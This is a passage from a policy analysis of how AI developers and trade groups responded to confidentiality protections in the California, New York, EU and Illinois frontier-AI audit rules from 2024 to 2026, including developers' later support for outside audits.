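Thirteen documents, or even 24, are a small sample, and not a random one. The sample consists of documents that their authors published or officials reprinted, so it could miss arguments that a company wanted to keep private. Percentages would mean little, so the tables give only counts. A second person coding the same letters might also fill in several cells differently, especially those for scope and vagueness.

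Documents known only through excerpts or press quotations are not in the tables, because an excerpt can't show that an argument is absent from the rest. They include at least six letters on SB 1047. Three are the letters from Meta, Google and Microsoft that journalists quoted. The other three came from trade and policy groups:

- SIIA and CTA (2024), the second being the Consumer Technology Association, warned of "perpetually uncertain liability" and of innovators leaving California.
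- The eight groups behind R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* complained that some of the bill's requirements went further than the EU's AI Act.
- Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that reporting safety incidents would burden start-ups.

If all six missing letters made secrecy central, it would be central in seven of nineteen American documents, the same number as cost is now. But Chamber of Progress put its argument about innovation and start-ups in a heading, so the count for cost would rise to at least eight. The missing letters could therefore make secrecy look much more important than it does now, but they could not put it ahead of cost.

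The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted the September 2025 letter on SB 53 with marked cuts at the beginning and end, so the complete letter may contain an objection that the table records as absent.

Five of the thirteen American documents address bill versions that did not require an audit: the coalition's letters of March and May 2024 and the three trade-group letters on SB 53. The coalition and trade groups had no reason to object to an auditor in these letters, so their silence is not evidence that they would have accepted one. Only the other eight documents can show how opponents reacted to an actual audit requirement, and two of them, the coalition's floor alert and veto request, share much of their text.

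The European evidence is even more limited. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports 1,117 submissions across three rounds of consultation, while the count here covers only five papers from three companies. One of the companies, Google, filed five other papers on the Code in Germany alone. A proper count would need the consultation responses, and Robert Gorwa has asked the European Commission to release all those from the first round.

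The largest gap in the evidence is private lobbying. Transformer reported that opponents of SB 53 raised trade secrets mostly in meetings at Wiener's office, and Alex Bores said the industry rejected New York's audit requirement in negotiations. Trade secrecy may well have mattered more in those conversations than in the letters. A company has some reason to make that argument privately, since publicly opposing outside access to its safety records could make people wonder what is in them.

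## Whether confidentiality protections changed developers' positions

No opponent of the four texts is known to have changed sides because of stronger confidentiality protections. These protections usually came with other concessions, though, so they may have helped. The clearest test came in May 2026, when Illinois lawmakers added strict confidentiality terms to a bill that mandated audits. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the bill, but the trade groups still opposed it.

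### What each text protected

A law can protect a developer's secrets by letting the company redact parts of what it publishes, exempting its documents from public-records requests, limiting which officials see them, or binding outside auditors to confidentiality.

| Text | What companies could withhold from the public | What officials would see | Terms for the outside auditor or evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
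| SB 1047, final | Parts of the protocol and audit report | Full versions on request, exempt from public-records law | Access to unredacted material; no specific duty of confidentiality |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Parts of the protocol and model reports | A high-level summary of the audit | Access to everything reasonably necessary |
| SB 53, final | Parts of the framework and model reports | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks, both exempt from public-records law | None, because the audit was gone |
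| RAISE Act, first print | Parts of the protocol and audit report | The audit report on request | Access to unredacted material |
| European Code, final | Sensitive commercial details in published summaries | Full documents, under the AI Act's confidentiality rule | Must agree to protect confidential information and have adequate security |

Legislators added some confidentiality protections to SB 53 as they removed its audit requirement. According to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers no longer had to publish their risk assessments for models they used only internally. Instead, they would send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which had to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". The office also had to keep trade secrets out of its annual reports.

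Most of these protections apply to publication and to files held by the state. Redaction keeps a training technique from Tamarack's rivals, but it doesn't stop an auditor who has read the unredacted file from disclosing it. Only a duty of confidentiality on the auditor addresses that risk, and the American texts of 2024 and 2025 contained little about such a duty. A developer could have put one in the auditor's contract, since it would have chosen and paid the auditor.

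### What happened when protection improved

By late August 2024, lawmakers had addressed Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about public-records requests for SB 1047's audit reports. The CalChamber coalition no longer mentioned the files the state would hold, but it still asked Newsom to veto the bill.

Complaints that SB 53 threatened trade secrets became more prominent as the bill's confidentiality protections improved. The trade groups first gave the issue its own heading in September 2025, after the bill had made the internal risk summaries confidential.

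Google signed the European Code in July 2025 but complained at the same time about requirements that exposed trade secrets.

Illinois is a better test because its bill kept the audit requirement while the confidentiality terms changed. The 11 May version, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), required large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2027. The auditor would see unredacted material where necessary. State officials could ask for the audit report, and the company could redact the officials' copy only where federal law required it.

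A second amendment, which the Illinois General Assembly received on 19 May, was much more protective. It let a developer require auditors to work on its premises, restrict their note-taking and stop them from copying or removing documents. The developer could now redact trade secrets from the state's copy too. It also exempted auditors' working papers from public-records law.

At Tamarack, the auditor might have to read the access logs in a locked room and leave without notes. She could still remember a valuable technique, but she couldn't take the file to her next client. But state officials would have no full report to compare with the redacted one. If Tamarack cut an embarrassing finding and called it a trade secret, the officials would depend on the auditor or an employee to tell them.

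The same amendment delayed the audit until 2028, set qualifications for auditors and barred them from having financial ties to developers. Auditors would report whether a company had "substantially complied" and describe material deviations, instead of reporting any noncompliance they identified, as the earlier version required.

Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that Anthropic, the non-profit Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency had requested or recommended changes. She didn't match the requests to specific clauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill.

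On 20 May, TechNet's representative still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Six days later, NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony* (2026) led with the claim that neither developers nor auditors could meet the audit requirement in time, although lawmakers had just delayed the requirement by a year.

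Adam Kovacevich, chief executive of Chamber of Progress, said the bill would make companies "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors", according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The new confidentiality terms evidently hadn't satisfied him, though he complained as much about the auditors' competence and the lack of standards as about confidentiality.

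| Bill | Better protection for secrets | Other changes around the same time | Positions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Public-records exemption for protocols and audit reports | Frontier Model Division abolished; perjury clause dropped; penalties narrowed | Anthropic cautiously favourable; CalChamber coalition opposed |
| SB 53, August and September 2025 | Internal risk assessments no longer published | Audit dropped; revenue threshold raised; maximum fine cut | Anthropic in favour; CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet "oppose unless amended" |
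| Illinois SB 315, May 2026 | Limits on auditors; trade-secret redactions in the state's copy; working papers exempt from public-records law | Audit delayed; auditors' qualifications set; test of compliance loosened | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour; TechNet, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress opposed |

Anthropic ended up more or less supporting each of the three bills, but it had also asked for many changes unrelated to confidentiality. None of the bills shows what it would have done if only the confidentiality terms had changed.

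### Why secrecy came up so rarely

Trade secrecy was a main objection in only two of the 24 documents checked in the previous section. All four texts already let companies redact sensitive material from what the public sees, so lobbyists with only a few pages may have had little reason to raise the issue. The response to Andreessen Horowitz's public-records complaint fits this explanation, since lawmakers fixed the problem within weeks.

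Companies may also have won these protections in private. In Illinois, the public objections Schweikert reported were about cost, auditors' qualifications and consistency with other states, yet the 19 May amendment contained detailed rules on note-taking and copying. Somebody must have wanted those rules, and a count of public letters would miss any request made privately.

The other explanation is that developers and their allies cared more about liability, cost and which companies the law covered. The best evidence is that the CalChamber coalition, in its last two documents, didn't object that SB 1047's final text gave auditors access to unredacted files without specifically requiring them to keep the files confidential. Redaction couldn't have solved that problem. The coalition may have expected contracts to take care of confidentiality.

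Both explanations could be partly true. A company may want to protect its secrets and still oppose a bill that protects them, for some other reason. The first explanation accounts for some of the silence about secrecy, but the second better explains the opposition that remained after protection improved.

Records of private negotiations would help most in answering this question, especially dated lists showing which changes each company wanted and which would have ended its opposition. If auditor confidentiality was near the top of those lists, it mattered more than the letters suggest. A bill in which lawmakers changed only the confidentiality terms would also be informative, but they rarely amend one thing at a time.

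Illinois may provide some evidence from 2028, because its law allows developers to restrict auditors but doesn't require them to. If most companies insist that auditors work in locked rooms without taking notes, they probably see a real risk of leaks. If they let auditors work much as their accountants do, the risk was probably never a strong reason to oppose audits. The evidence won't be perfect, because a company could also use the restrictions to obstruct an auditor it dislikes.

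### What developers showed outsiders voluntarily

Developers' conduct suggests that they were willing to accept outside access when they controlled the terms. In its August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) cited a federal agreement that covered evaluations of its models' national security capabilities, and Anthropic had promised to commission outside reviews of its own compliance.

OpenAI also let METR evaluate GPT-5 that summer. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), METR wrote that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had access to the model's reasoning traces, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

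That arrangement combined a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI's right to approve the report. Both can protect the company's secrets, but the right of approval could also let it soften or block a conclusion it dislikes. A legal mandate can keep the nondisclosure agreement and remove the right of approval, so a developer that volunteers for evaluation might still oppose a mandate, even one that protected every trade secret.

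In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a policy framework that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), would forbid evaluators to copy, keep or disclose confidential information, including a model's architecture, size and cost. Evaluators could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. They would also read the unredacted risk report and say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate.

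By July 2026, the federal government was testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, although it had not finished the rules for these tests. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach" to them. He complained about unpredictability and didn't suggest that the testers had endangered OpenAI's secrets.

Contact with an evaluator became part of a dispute inside OpenAI that autumn. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that a company investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns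 or speaking out".

The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. If the researchers mishandled sensitive information, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to act, and the case shows that working with evaluators carries a risk of disclosure. If Korbak's account is more complete, employees may become reluctant to answer questions even from evaluators the company has invited in. OpenAI had endorsed mandatory audits that year, and neither account shows that it opposed them.

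The case shows why an auditor needs access to people as well as documents. The Illinois law gives auditors a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", but its audit clause doesn't mention interviews. Anthropic's framework would entitle evaluators to reasonable answers to their questions.

### SB 813

The trade groups CalChamber, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA opposed the register of auditors in California's AB 1405. In a letter quoted in the committee's analysis of SB 813, they said auditors should be certified professionals who would face consequences for misconduct, work to clear standards and owe their clients a "duty of confidentiality" covering trade secrets. Confidentiality was one of several requirements, and the groups added that the auditing profession barely existed.

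The committee concluded from the letter that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for auditors, not a lack of interest in auditing. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 was meant to provide that framework. The version before the committee on 1 July 2026 would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, a minimum one covering compliance with state law and an advanced one recognising systems that went well beyond it. Auditors able to assess systems against the advanced standard could become "independent verification organizations".

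CalChamber took an "oppose unless amended" position, arguing that seven people couldn't have the expertise to set standards for everything from health care to cybersecurity, and that the bill didn't make clear whether the standards would be advice or binding rules. TechNet opposed the bill outright because Ohio and Connecticut were developing similar schemes, so companies could face conflicting definitions of best practice.

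These complaints about SB 813's design are reasonable, but they make the committee's conclusion look generous, because two of the groups that had complained about missing standards now opposed a body that would write them. The groups could answer that they wanted standards from established professional bodies, and the committee's amendments partly addressed this. The amendments gave an accountant a seat on the commission and directed it to follow existing auditing standards where practicable. They also directed it to accept reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, which would reduce the cost of complying with different state rules.

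Confidentiality hardly featured in this argument. The July version listed reasons to suspend an auditor, such as conflicts of interest and misleading reports, but did not include leaking a client's secrets. The objections the committee quoted from CalChamber and TechNet didn't mention the omission. This is some evidence that secrecy wasn't their main concern, but it is weak because the scheme was voluntary, and a company afraid of leaks could decline to hire a verification organisation.

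Fathom sponsored SB 813, and its supporters included the Omidyar Network, Oakland Privacy and the Alliance for Secure AI. Two other safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, would support the bill if it were amended. The committee's July list included no frontier developer as a supporter or opponent.

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency, which will set requirements for the verification organisations' expertise, methods and independence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

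AB 1405 sets stricter rules for auditors. The agency must set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only those registered may carry out the audits AB 1405 covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). BSA opposed both bills because California would be creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing.

Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". Together, the laws establish who may conduct an audit if another law requires one. Such rules were much of what opponents said was missing in 2025, when SB 53 lost its audit clause.

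### Where developers stood in 2026

Anthropic had become the most demanding of the developers on outside testing. In March 2024, it expected the law to eventually require some form of third-party testing but thought it wasn't yet obvious what form would work. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. His proposal goes much further than SB 1047, whose final version didn't let an auditor stop a release.

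OpenAI moved further from its earlier position. It had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and sought an exemption from California's rules in 2025. In 2026 it supported the Illinois bill, and by July Lehane was listing "independent, objective audits" among the core elements of a state law. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, even Nathan Calvin, who had worked for a sponsor of SB 1047, was pleasantly surprised.

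On the day Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, OpenAI announced its support for both. The legislature had already passed them, so the company risked little by endorsing them. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, also supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the California bills before and had reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities". He did not cite better protection for trade secrets as a reason.

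That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Lehane also wanted states to copy one another's laws until Congress adopted the common version, and backing Illinois served that strategy. His claim that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 is hard to reconcile with his August 2025 letter.

OpenAI's attitude to cost had changed too. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company wanted California to strengthen SB 53, although its own new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed research. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said competitors might find such costs harder to absorb. A large developer could therefore benefit in 2026 from a rule that had been a burden in 2024, whether or not the rule protected confidential information.

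OpenAI had backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which experts told Fortune (2026) was a markedly weak way to hold companies responsible for catastrophes. Lehane later told WIRED that the company's blanket support was an oversight and that it had never supported the bill's liability shield. Schweikert reported that the May amendments to SB 315 clarified that the bill created no civil liability. Any developer that supported SB 315 after that was supporting an audit requirement that protected its secrets and did not expose it to private lawsuits under the new law.

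The developers' trade groups changed their positions much less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a "fierce tech lobby", which didn't include Anthropic or OpenAI, against the Illinois bill. Chamber of Progress, which fought the bill until the day it passed, lists Google among its partners, but that is weak evidence of Google's own view of the audit.

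The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law otherwise closely follows the California and New York laws.

Sensitive information still affected OpenAI's view of who should organise the checks. In September, Lehane wrote that the company would prefer Congress to require technical assessments, partly because federal policymakers could set consistent rules for security and access to "highly sensitive information". A similar federal approach to audits appears in a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year and give it access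 to unredacted material, records and staff. In July, Lehane had called the work on that draft "a productive step forward".
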